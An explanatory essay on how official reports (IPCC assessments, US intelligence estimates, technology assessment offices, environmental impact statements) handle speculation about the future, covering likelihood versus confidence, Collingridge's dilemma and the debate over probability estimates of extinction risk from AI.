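# Forward-looking speculation in official reports on emerging technology

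## What counts as speculation in an official report

An official report is one that a government or an international body issues or commissions to inform decisions. Civil servants write some of them, and independent experts write others under a public mandate. Governments order such reports on the climate, foreign weapons programmes, gene editing and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). The people who order them mostly want to know what will happen, but the writers know more about the past than about the future, so they have to decide how much to say about what comes next.

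Deciding whether to go beyond the established facts is awkward in any official report, and most awkward when the subject is a new technology, because its main effects still lie ahead. A report that keeps to the facts may leave out what the reader needed, while one that goes further may give a guess official authority. Such a guess is usually called "speculation", but people often use the word for any statement about the future. That is too broad, because a report's claim about 2035 can be better supported than its claim about last year.

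### Who writes these reports

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its member governments commission its assessments of published climate research. Teams of scientists, called lead authors, write the chapters. Review editors check, among other things, that every team describes uncertainty in the same terms. Governments are also the main readers, and their delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line before the IPCC publishes it.

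A national intelligence estimate is the most formal assessment of a security question that the US intelligence agencies produce. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) describes how one is prepared. Executive branch officials usually request an estimate, but Congress sometimes does. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside specialists, oversees the work. One or more analysts draft the text, senior officials from all the agencies review it, and the agency heads and the Director of National Intelligence consider it together. An agency that disagrees can put its own view in the text or in a footnote. The estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. Its main conclusions, called key judgements, appear at the front, and the government occasionally releases only those to the public.

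Technology assessment offices work for legislatures. Congress set up the best known, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972, after members had complained for a decade that they depended on the executive branch for scientific advice. Its task was to give Congress early indications of a technology's probable good and bad effects. A bipartisan board from both chambers oversaw the office, and its staff gathered expert opinion and wrote about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) recounts that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has since taken up part of the job.

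### Five statements about one battery

In an invented example, a new type of battery cost $225 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2021 and $100 in 2026, a fall of about 15% a year. An author could write any of the following.

| Kind of statement | The battery sentence |
|---|---|
| Finding | "Between 2021 and 2026 the cost of the battery fell by about 15% a year." |
| Projection | "If the cost goes on falling by 15% a year, it will be about $44 in 2031." |
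| Forecast | "The battery will cost less than $50 in 2031." |
| Scenario | "It is 2031. Cheap batteries have replaced the gas plants that covered the evening peak, and grid operators cannot buy enough lithium." |
| Speculation | "By 2040 the battery will have driven fossil fuels out of electricity." |

A finding is a statement about the past or present that its authors have supported to the standard they set for the report. For example, anyone with the price records can check a finding about past prices.

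A projection states what follows if stated conditions hold. Here the condition is a steady 15% fall, which gives $100 × 0.85⁵ ≈ $44. The author does not claim that the fall will continue. A forecast drops the condition and states what will happen, with or without a probability ("a 60% chance of less than $50" is a forecast too). According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a short glossary for users of climate data, a projection becomes a forecast when it is described as "most likely". The Congressional Research Service quotes a participant in the intelligence process who denied that estimates are predictions and called them judgements about "the likely course of events". By the definition above, such judgements are forecasts.

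A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, and its author does not claim it is the likely one. Reisinger, Cammarano and colleagues define scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts" in *Annex I*, the glossary to the IPCC's sixth synthesis report. Authors normally write several scenarios to cover the range of what might happen. Emergency planners often prepare for a single severe but plausible version of a risk, which they call the reasonable worst case.

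Speculation differs from the other categories because it depends on a claim's support rather than its grammar. A forward-looking claim is speculation when its support falls short of the standard applied to the same report's findings. The 2040 sentence in the table is grammatically a forecast. It counts as speculation, even though it might come true, because five years of prices for one product cannot support a conclusion about the whole electricity system fourteen years later.

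That shortfall is what people mean when they say a claim "outruns the evidence". Whether the 2031 forecast of less than $50 does so depends on what else the author knows. If several manufacturers show the same trend, and engineers can name the savings that larger factories will bring, the forecast may meet the standard. But if the raw materials alone cost $60, the trend has to flatten before it reaches $50, and the forecast is wrong however smooth the past five years look. An author who finds a gap can look for more support or claim less. For example, "the battery will probably be cheaper in 2031 than it is now" needs much less support than a specific price does.

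The standard for speculation varies from one report to the next. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks climate authors to judge the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the level of agreement, and to leave a "traceable account" of both in the chapter. Authors may use expert judgement as long as they explain it. The *Analytic Standards* (2015) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, require analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, and not to avoid a difficult judgement for fear of being wrong. A sentence about a foreign battery maker's plans that rests on one well-placed source could therefore be an ordinary judgement in an intelligence estimate and speculation in a climate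 chapter. Calling a claim speculative tells readers little unless the critic names the standard. Authors could avoid the criticism by lowering their standard for everything, but their findings would then be less valuable.

### Likelihood and confidence

Two more terms are easy to confuse. Likelihood is how probable an outcome is. Confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is.

Two estimates can give the same probability with very different amounts of evidence behind them. A fair coin has a one in two chance of landing heads, and Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, point out that an analyst should hold that estimate with high confidence, because new information, such as a close look at the coin, would hardly change it. An engineer who has no idea whether a device that nobody has ever switched on will work might also say "fifty-fifty", but with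 almost no basis for the number.

If the engineer treats every possible success rate for the device, from 0% to 100%, as equally credible, the average is 50%, which is where "fifty-fifty" comes from. One successful trial raises the estimate to 67%, and ten successes in a row raise it to 92%. Ten heads in a row from a coin that everyone knows is fair leave the estimate at 50%. The device's estimate changes because the engineer's belief is initially spread evenly over all possible success rates, whereas belief about the coin is concentrated on 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, call this spread of belief over the possible probabilities "second-order uncertainty".

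Likelihood can also change while confidence stays the same. A card drawn from a well-shuffled deck has a one in two chance of being black, a one in four chance of being a diamond and a one in thirteen chance of being an ace, and the reasoning behind each figure is equally solid. To keep the two ideas separate, Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid IPCC authors to use "about as likely as not", which stands for a probability of 33 to 66%, to mean that nobody knows. The phrase is part of the IPCC's calibrated language, a fixed list of words that each stand for a range of probability or a grade of evidence. The US intelligence agencies have their own list.

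The distinction has affected decisions. Friedman and Zeckhauser retell an episode from the memoir of Michael Hayden, who as director of the CIA briefed President George W. Bush in 2007 on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden had no real doubt that the site belonged to a weapons programme, but he could offer that judgement only with low confidence because the analysts could find no reprocessing plant and no work on a weapon. Bush replied that the doctrine of preemption required an imminent threat, and decided not to strike.

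Sources disagree about whether an estimate can sensibly combine near-certainty with low confidence. A research paper from the US National Intelligence University describes likelihood and confidence as "distinct but related" and gives an invented example of a nonsensical estimate: one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, with low confidence (NIU, 2024). That seems right for an invasion, since it is hard to see what could make an analyst nearly sure except good evidence. But Friedman and Zeckhauser, who grant that certainty and confidence usually rise together, describe a case of near-certainty without any evidence about the person concerned. A doctor can tell a patient who has had no tests that she very probably does not have some rare disease, simply because so few people have it.

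### Why emerging technology is the hard case

Coin tosses follow a simple theory, and climate scientists have long temperature records and the physics of heat. The author of a report on a new technology often has neither a long record nor an established theory. The battery's record consists of five annual changes, and no settled theory connects them to the sixth. The author has to judge whether other batteries are a good guide. The technology also keeps changing during drafting and review, which take months or years, so the version the author studied may be obsolete by the time the report is finished.

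David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem known as Collingridge's dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow", a phrase Genus and Stirling quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

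Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but so much depended on the car that changing it had become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that at this late stage the companies and workers who make their living from a technology also defend it.

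Collingridge thought better prediction would not help, and advised giving up on forecasting in favor of decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. That would make forward-looking passages in official reports largely pointless. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, found a flaw in the argument. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without predicting roughly how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have put a price on monitoring for air pollution, because nobody knew to look for it.

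Croy's other reply was that ignorance comes in degrees. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to foresee than those of the petrol car in 1908, because people had lived with cars for most of a century. Genus and Stirling find a similar point in Collingridge's own work, that knowledge about a whole class of similar decisions can help to avoid big mistakes even when knowledge of the particular technology is missing. Both points weaken the dilemma without removing it. People writing an early report have some evidence about the future when it could be most useful, but it is hard to measure how much. Recent international reports on AI call this the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may mean acting wrongly but waiting for evidence may mean acting too late.

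Any body that reports on a new technology has to decide whether and how to publish forward-looking claims that fall short of its own standard for findings. One option is to leave them out. Climate assessors include them with a graded label for the strength of the support. Intelligence analysts state the odds, so that a decision maker can weigh a small chance of disaster against the cost of preventing it. Technology assessment offices describe several possible futures without giving odds for any of them, and set out the options open to legislators.

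## The case for reporting only what the evidence supports

The simplest policy is to leave doubtful claims out. Its defenders argue that readers trust whatever an official report contains, and so may mistake a guess for a finding. They add that some of the probabilities experts offer for new technologies have no sound basis, and that studying distant possibilities takes time away from existing problems.

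### Official authority

Most readers of an official report cannot check it, so they trust the issuing body to have done so. If a newspaper columnist writes that a new battery will replace fossil fuels in electricity generation by 2040, readers know it is one person's opinion. If an energy ministry prints the same sentence next to a table of battery prices, readers have reason to think somebody has checked it as carefully as the prices.

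In *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), Roco and Bainbridge collected essays on what people might gain from combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Both editors worked at the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. One chapter was titled "General Statements and Visionary Projects", so readers of the book knew roughly what kind of claim to expect there. That August a news story, *When brains meet computer brawn* (2002), opened with people linking their brains into a global collective intelligence, people living well beyond 100 years, and computers uploading parts of a personality to a network. The journalist wrote that all of this could happen this century with the right investment, and cited a report from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. The story kept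 the word "could", but its readers would attribute the claim to two government bodies, and would hardly guess that the contributors to the visionary chapter included Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives.

Authors can meet this objection by stating what is unknown. "Nobody knows whether cheap batteries will displace fossil fuels by 2040, and five years of price data are not enough to tell" is a claim about present knowledge. An author can support it by reviewing the research, so a policy of printing only supported claims allows it. Even a far-fetched possibility can be included in this form.

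Nobody can prove that most imaginable inventions are impossible, so a report could label an endless list of them as possible. Readers will reasonably assume that the few it includes are there because its authors take them seriously. The authors therefore need evidence for their choice of possibilities as well as for each sentence. They also need to say what they mean by "possible". In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) complains that nanotechnology enthusiasts confuse physical possibility, meaning that no law of nature forbids something, with technical possibility, meaning that people can build it.

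### Probabilities without a basis

A number can mislead more than a vague phrase, because people expect a number to come from a method. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have misled people in this way. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a good record on similar questions, and that none of these works for extinction from AI.

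Past cases are a good guide to risk in car insurance. An insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the group takes some judgement, but a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to forecast this way. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, but Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, suggests that a Greek exit could still be treated as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

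Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids by taking the rate at which frequency falls with size across thousands of small impacts and extending it to impacts larger than any they have observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of the computing power that a human-level system would need. That estimate usually starts from a guess about the human brain and does not address whether people could control the system.

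The remaining basis for estimating risks such as extinction from AI is judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and forecasting experts spent months trying to persuade each other about such risks. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasting experts gave figures too close to zero to show on a graph of the results. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

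Past scores may not show which forecaster to believe about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this floor changes only 1% of the second forecaster's answers and worsens her score only slightly on each. Under the logarithmic rule, a common method of scoring forecasts, the two average scores differ by roughly 0.01², or 0.0001. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the chance variation in an average of N scores is about √(0.1/N). This falls well below 0.0001 only when N reaches the order of a hundred million questions.

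That figure depends on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough to show with 95% confidence who is better. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. A patient organiser could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks, which Narayanan and Kapoor call undetectable. Their other objection still holds, because skill at predicting rare floods or bank failures might not carry over to AI.

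Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI tend to be too high. The logarithmic rule for scoring forecasts gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to pick a number at the high end. People who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to become AI researchers. These estimates can have large consequences, since even a 1% chance of billions of deaths would seem to justify drastic measures. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they can examine, and a bare percentage is not such a reason. It may not even convey how worried the speaker is. Lina Khan, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist and gave an estimate of 15%, about a thousand times higher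 than what Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic.

Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked why the same policies should not also have to work if it is high. They answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. That may be a sound rule for legislators, but it is less clear that it applies to report writers, who restrict nobody by describing a risk.

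*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends putting probabilities on unique and distant events and argues that they can help policymakers. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus. But the two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor would let forecasters keep publishing, but want each forecast to come with its method and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for providing both. They also see a place in policy for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. Although they disagree with a short public statement about extinction risk, they call it "admirably blunt" because its signatories did not pretend to have a number. They object to printing odds that nobody can explain, which gives an official report no reason to leave the subject out.

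### "If" and "then"

Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, would leave out more. Writing about visions of human enhancement, such as endless life or machines that read thoughts, he describes how a conditional comes to be treated as a fact. Someone supposes that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder, a conditional Nordmann calls "perfectly legitimate". This then becomes an accusation that anyone who doubts that research can soon deliver immortality is complicit in murder. The "if" has dropped out, although nobody has produced any evidence for the treatment, and an imaginary future is now used to justify demands on people and budgets in the present.

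One of his examples comes from the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed patients spell words on a screen by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. The minutes add that, with similar progress, patients might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. But two measurements are almost no basis for predicting the speed in 2020. It would have reached about 170 bits a minute, or 22 letters, if it had kept rising by the same amount each year, but 1.4 million bits if it had kept multiplying by twenty every four years. A projection is only as good as the evidence that its condition will hold, and nobody had evidence that progress would continue at a similar rate.

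Nordmann also cites the 2002 report on converging technologies, which suggested that a new kind of visual communication could sometimes replace speech. He rejects what he takes to be the underlying idea, that people need technology to realise their full potential. He regards ethical concern as a scarce resource, so people who debate thought-reading machines have less time for deep brain stimulation, a treatment that already alters patients' movements and moods. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) made the same criticism of most writing on the ethics of nanotechnology.

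He gives examples of this crowding out but does not measure it. The best example may be "grey goo". In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler imagined self-replicating machines, too small to see, that would consume the world. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, describe how the image dominated public ideas about nanotechnology for years, until Drexler himself complained that fear of it was hindering research. They think it probably also drew attention away from the less dramatic question of whether nanoparticles are toxic.

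The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. As King and colleagues present her argument, some possible futures would be very harmful and others very good, and people need to think about the ethics in advance to know which to avoid and which to pursue. If ethicists wait for problems to arrive, science develops without moral guidance. Roache adds that a low probability is not a sufficient reason to ignore a possible future. A rescue team searches for a child lost in a cave even when it will probably fail. People also saw the sense in preparing for a time when no drug worked against resistant bacteria, even while some drugs still did.

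King and colleagues object that, taken literally, this argument would require people to consider every possible future, which nobody has time to do. If several children are lost in several caves, rescuers should start where they are most likely to succeed. They add that resistant bacteria were already killing patients, so a policy of dealing with current problems would have caught them. But they accept that some unlikely outcomes are grave enough to deserve attention now, and they conclude that people should weigh an outcome's size and likelihood together, favoring problems that are present or close. This compromise is sensible, but it is incompatible with a rule of silence, because nobody can weigh a distant possibility against a present problem until somebody has described it and said something about its chances.

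In genetics, preparation proved useful even though a forecast was wrong. In 1999 Francis Collins, then director of the US National Human Genome Research Institute, described an imagined patient in 2010 whose doctor would use a set of genetic tests to choose preventive drugs. Medicine had not reached that point by 2010. Meanwhile, the Human Genome Project had spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, including how employers and insurers might use genetic information. King and colleagues credit that work with helping to produce suitable guidelines and legislation.

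Judgments about what is incredible also go out of date. In 2007 Nordmann criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for urging people to consider human-level AI by 2050, which Nordmann treated as one more incredible future. By 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams, a test they consider too weak to matter for policy. Leaving the subject out of an official report in 2007 because it sounded absurd would have been a poor choice.

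Nordmann offers authors a better guide than their own disbelief. He does not object to warnings about climate change, because people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real. When a vision already attracts research money, he would examine it as a claim made today, asking how credible it is and what problem it would solve. Authors can answer those questions with ordinary findings.

### The worst-case rule

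American officials have had to apply a version of this policy. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement for any major project that would significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, an advisory body in the president's office, issued regulations for these statements, including one on missing information. An agency had to admit what it did not know and obtain the missing information unless the cost was exorbitant. If it could not obtain the information and still wanted to go ahead, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

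The first appeals court to interpret the worst-case rule was hearing a dispute over a deepwater port at Galveston, Texas. According to the journal article *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs*, a supertanker using the port might have spilled much of its oil into the estuary, and the court held the Army Corps of Engineers to the rule. Other agencies and businesses feared that judges would require analysis of ever more remote disasters. In 1983 the Council proposed guidance that would apply the duty only above some threshold of probability. *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (Yost, 1983) defended the original as a simple rule for rare but important cases, and others warned that a threshold would weaken the analysis of unlikely but severe outcomes. The Council withdrew the guidance in 1984.

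In 1986 the Council on Environmental Quality replaced its rule requiring worst-case analysis, explaining in the Federal Register that such analysis could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Under the new rule, an agency that could not obtain information had to say that it was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the existing "credible scientific evidence", and evaluate the effects by methods that scientists generally accept. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support, did not rest on "pure conjecture" and kept within "the rule of reason", a phrase that courts use for common sense.

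The agency still had to include responsible minority opinions as well as the majority view, and its admission of ignorance was a labelled possibility of the kind described above. The Council did not require probabilities but encouraged agencies to print them when they were reliable. The test would have excluded a disaster for which nobody could suggest a mechanism, but a supertanker spill at Galveston would have passed easily, since tankers had spilled oil before and scientists could estimate where it would go.

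Readings of the test differed on how much it excluded. Weiss, in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, read it as a probability threshold, which would let officials declare a risk too unlikely to examine. The Council, however, had told commenters in the Federal Register that missing information triggered the duty, and that credibility was the standard for the evidence the agency then used. Under that reading, officials have to look at a risk before they can dismiss it. The Ninth Circuit went further and kept ordering worst-case analyses after 1986 because, as O'Meara (1989) reported in *Worst Case Analysis*, it traced the duty to earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court rejected the Ninth Circuit's view in 1989.

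The test lasted until 2025, when the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) deleted every version of the regulations, effective 11 April. The Council acted because of doubts about its authority, rather than because the test was too strict or too loose. President Trump had revoked the 1977 order that directed the Council to write regulations, and the Council concluded that without the order it might have no power to bind other agencies. The Council's final rule of the same title (2026) confirmed the deletion after about 108,000 comments, some 90,000 of them form letters. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the main framework now consists of each agency's own procedures. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable conclusions in these reviews, so officials who leave out an unlikely disaster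 probably face less risk from a lawsuit than before.

In the same month Trump signed an executive order on "Gold Standard Science", which applies to federal agencies generally. One clause says agencies should base decisions on highly unlikely and overly precautionary scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenario is otherwise pertinent. The order's main example from climate science is the highest emissions scenario. The clause covers only what officials rely on in decisions, not everything they publish. It also screens scenarios by their likelihood, whereas the 1986 test screened them by the evidence for them. Under the 1986 test, an agency with excellent data showing a one in 10,000 chance that a dam will fail could analyse the failure. Under the order, its officials first have to decide whether the failure is too unlikely to rely on and, if so, whether it is pertinent enough to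 keep.

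## The case for graded labels: climate assessments

The IPCC lets its authors include a weakly supported claim about the future as long as they openly grade the support for it. The grade describes the current state of research, so reviewers can check it before anyone can check the claim itself.

The main argument for printing such claims is practical. An engineer deciding how high to build a flood wall needs to know about unlikely but severe outcomes as well as the expected one, because risk depends on both probability and consequences. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore encourage IPCC authors to describe the extremes of the possible range, with numbers where possible and in words otherwise.

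Grades also let readers follow a claim as the evidence grows. In 1996 the IPCC wrote that the "balance of evidence" suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. In 2007 it called it "very likely" that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. In 2021 it dropped the qualifier and stated human influence as a fact. If the IPCC had published only established facts, it would have told governments little about the cause of warming for 25 years. But this was a claim about the past, and new measurements arrived every year. Evidence for a claim about 2040 may not build up so steadily.

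### From evidence to label

The current procedure dates from 2010. It applies to the main conclusions of a chapter, which the IPCC calls "key findings". These include projections as well as statements about the past.

Authors first rate the evidence, which may come from theory, measurements, models or expert judgement, as "limited", "medium" or "robust" based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion, so ten studies of one dataset may be weaker evidence than three that use different data.

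They then grade agreement as "low", "medium" or "high", meaning agreement among scientists in the field, not among the people writing the chapter. Agreement is different from consistency, since a few poor studies can all give the same result without persuading anybody.

Next, the authors combine the two grades, without a formula, into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but two teams can reasonably choose different levels for the same pair of grades. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two grades without a confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to keep low-confidence claims for "areas of major concern" and to explain why they included them. An author therefore cannot justify including a remote possibility just by labelling it.

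Authors add a likelihood term only if they can put a probability on the outcome, using statistics, models or a formal survey of experts. They should normally have high or very high confidence in the finding before they do this, and in that case they need not state the confidence level.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
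| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% chance is both "likely" and "extremely likely", but an author who knows the figure should choose the more informative term. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an explicit range, such as 90–95%, when authors have one. Readers often interpret the terms differently from the definitions in the table.

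The invented battery cost $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2026. Suppose a draft report includes the sentence "The battery will cost less than $50 in 2031." The authors have five years of prices from one manufacturer, and engineers disagree about whether the price can keep falling. Under the procedure, the authors would print the sentence with "limited evidence, low agreement" after it, or leave it out if nothing important depended on the price.

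Now suppose that six manufacturers report the same trend, that independent engineering studies identify the savings needed to get below $50, and that most specialists accept those studies. The evidence is robust and agreement is high, so the authors can have high confidence. If 800 of 1,000 runs of a cost model also end below $50, they can write that the battery "will likely cost less than $50 in 2031", or state the probability as 80%.

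Even then, a model's results cover only the possibilities its builders included. If every run assumes that lithium stays cheap, the 80% leaves out the risk of a shortage. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate this kind of error, and they ask authors to estimate it. They also warn that groups drift towards a shared view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion.

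Most forecasts about a new technology are more like the first version of the battery sentence than the second. If nearly every forecast in a report is labeled "limited evidence, low agreement", the labels are accurate but do not help a reader decide which forecasts to take seriously.

### Why the guidance changed

The IPCC's three groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and adaptation to them, and ways to cut emissions. In the first assessment, only the physical-science group used formal terms for uncertainty. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000 because chapter teams had been describing uncertainty in many ways. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, teams adapted the guidance to suit their own literature, and the emissions group did not use it at all. Readers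 still could not easily compare chapters.

The next version, the IPCC's *Guidance Notes for Lead Authors* (2005), offered three scales. One, a table of evidence and agreement, suited the emissions group, whose material was mostly social science. The likelihood scale was almost the same as the present one. The confidence scale was numerical, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, "medium" about 5 in 10 and "low" about 2 in 10. All three groups now used some of the official language, but the physical scientists mostly chose likelihood, the impacts group mixed likelihood with confidence, and the emissions group kept to evidence and agreement.

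The numbers on the confidence scale caused two problems. An author who thought a claim had an 80% chance of being true could call it "likely" or give it "high confidence", and readers could not tell whether the choice was based on a calculation. Authors could also attach a number to a claim too vague to check. If a report gives an 8 in 10 chance that climate change will harm "many" coastal towns, nobody can check the claim without knowing how many towns count as "many".

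An outside review in 2010 recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to assign probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, an annex to the 2010 guidance, explains that the guidance removed the numbers from the scale so that readers would not mistake confidence for probability. The guidance also made evidence and agreement the basis of every main conclusion in all three working groups.

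The 2010 guidance also changed how authors choose between the scales. The 2005 notes listed six situations, from a variable that might rise or fall to one with a full probability distribution, and told authors to go as far down the list as they could. The 2010 guidance kept the six situations but no longer presented them as a hierarchy. It asked authors to choose whatever was most informative for the reader, given the kind of evidence they had.

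Some risk researchers dispute the decision to remove the numbers. Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn argued in 2015 that a person's degree of belief in a claim is what many statisticians mean by its probability, so confidence could be expressed as a number. Their argument is reasonable for a single well-defined claim, but the IPCC also has to grade claims that nobody has defined well enough to bet on, and a number would hide that vagueness.

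### How authors use the labels

Katharine Mach and colleagues (2017) counted the official terms in the fourth and fifth assessments. In the fifth, authors used more terms, relied more on confidence terms, and put fewer low-certainty statements in the summaries for policymakers. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, extended the count to three special reports from 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice. The summaries of the fourth assessment averaged 4.3 terms a page, compared with 11.0 in the summary of the land report and 10.8 in that of the ocean report.

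Confidence levels made up 79% of the terms in the summary on 1.5°C, 94% in the one on land and 98.5% in the one on oceans. Separate grades for evidence and agreement were common in the chapters but made up at most 1.5% of the terms in the summaries. Low-certainty statements were also common in the chapters but rare in the summaries.

Janzwood also interviewed 14 people who had written or overseen the land and ocean reports. They gave two reasons for dropping uncertain claims: the summary has little space, and governments ask why they are being told things the authors have little confidence in. These are reasonable editorial decisions, but they weaken the case for labels. The summary is the part most policymakers read, and it comes close to the policy of silence that labels were supposed to make unnecessary. Improvements in the science cannot explain why a chapter and its own summary differ,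 though they might explain a fall in low-certainty statements from one assessment to the next.

Governments add to the pressure when their delegates meet to approve the summary. At the 2021 session, the Saudi delegation repeatedly challenged wording that lacked an official term or a number. It objected to "unequivocally", for example, and to calling an influence "dominant" instead of "main". Germany sometimes asked why a statement needed a qualifier at all. *Uncertainty* presents the Saudi interventions as a way of slowing the meeting, and adds that authors leave some contentious claims out of the summary because they expect such disputes.

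Authors also do not always use the procedure to choose labels. Some of those Janzwood interviewed wrote their text first and added the labels near the deadline. A chapter leader strongly encouraged one author to end every section with a labelled sentence. Most interviewees thought that confidence followed more or less mechanically from evidence and agreement, but two thought that stating confidence also meant taking personal responsibility for the claim.

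A 2018 survey of IPCC experts found similar variation. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reports that 81% of physical scientists said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the 81% figure is rough. The experts raised their confidence more for better evidence than for greater agreement. The guidance says to assign no confidence level to a claim with weak evidence and low agreement, but only 12% of the experts declined to assign one when given such a claim.

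Some of the difference between disciplines comes from the subject matter. One respondent asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" The question has no sensible answer on a scale from 0 to 100%, but the choice of economic theory affects almost every estimate of what a climate policy will cost. *Uncertainty* makes the related criticism that conclusions tend not to become key findings if they cannot be given an official term. Useful, detailed studies of how particular communities respond to change may therefore be left out.

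### Confidence in a likelihood

Kause and colleagues also asked the experts what range of probabilities they would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely" when each came with high or medium confidence. The official range for "likely" is 66–100% whatever the confidence. Half of the experts' ranges for "likely" fell inside it when the confidence was high, but only 18% did when it was medium. For "very unlikely", 42% fell inside the official range with high confidence and 20% with medium. The experts gave estimates closer to 50% when the confidence was medium, as if they took lower confidence to mean a less extreme probability.

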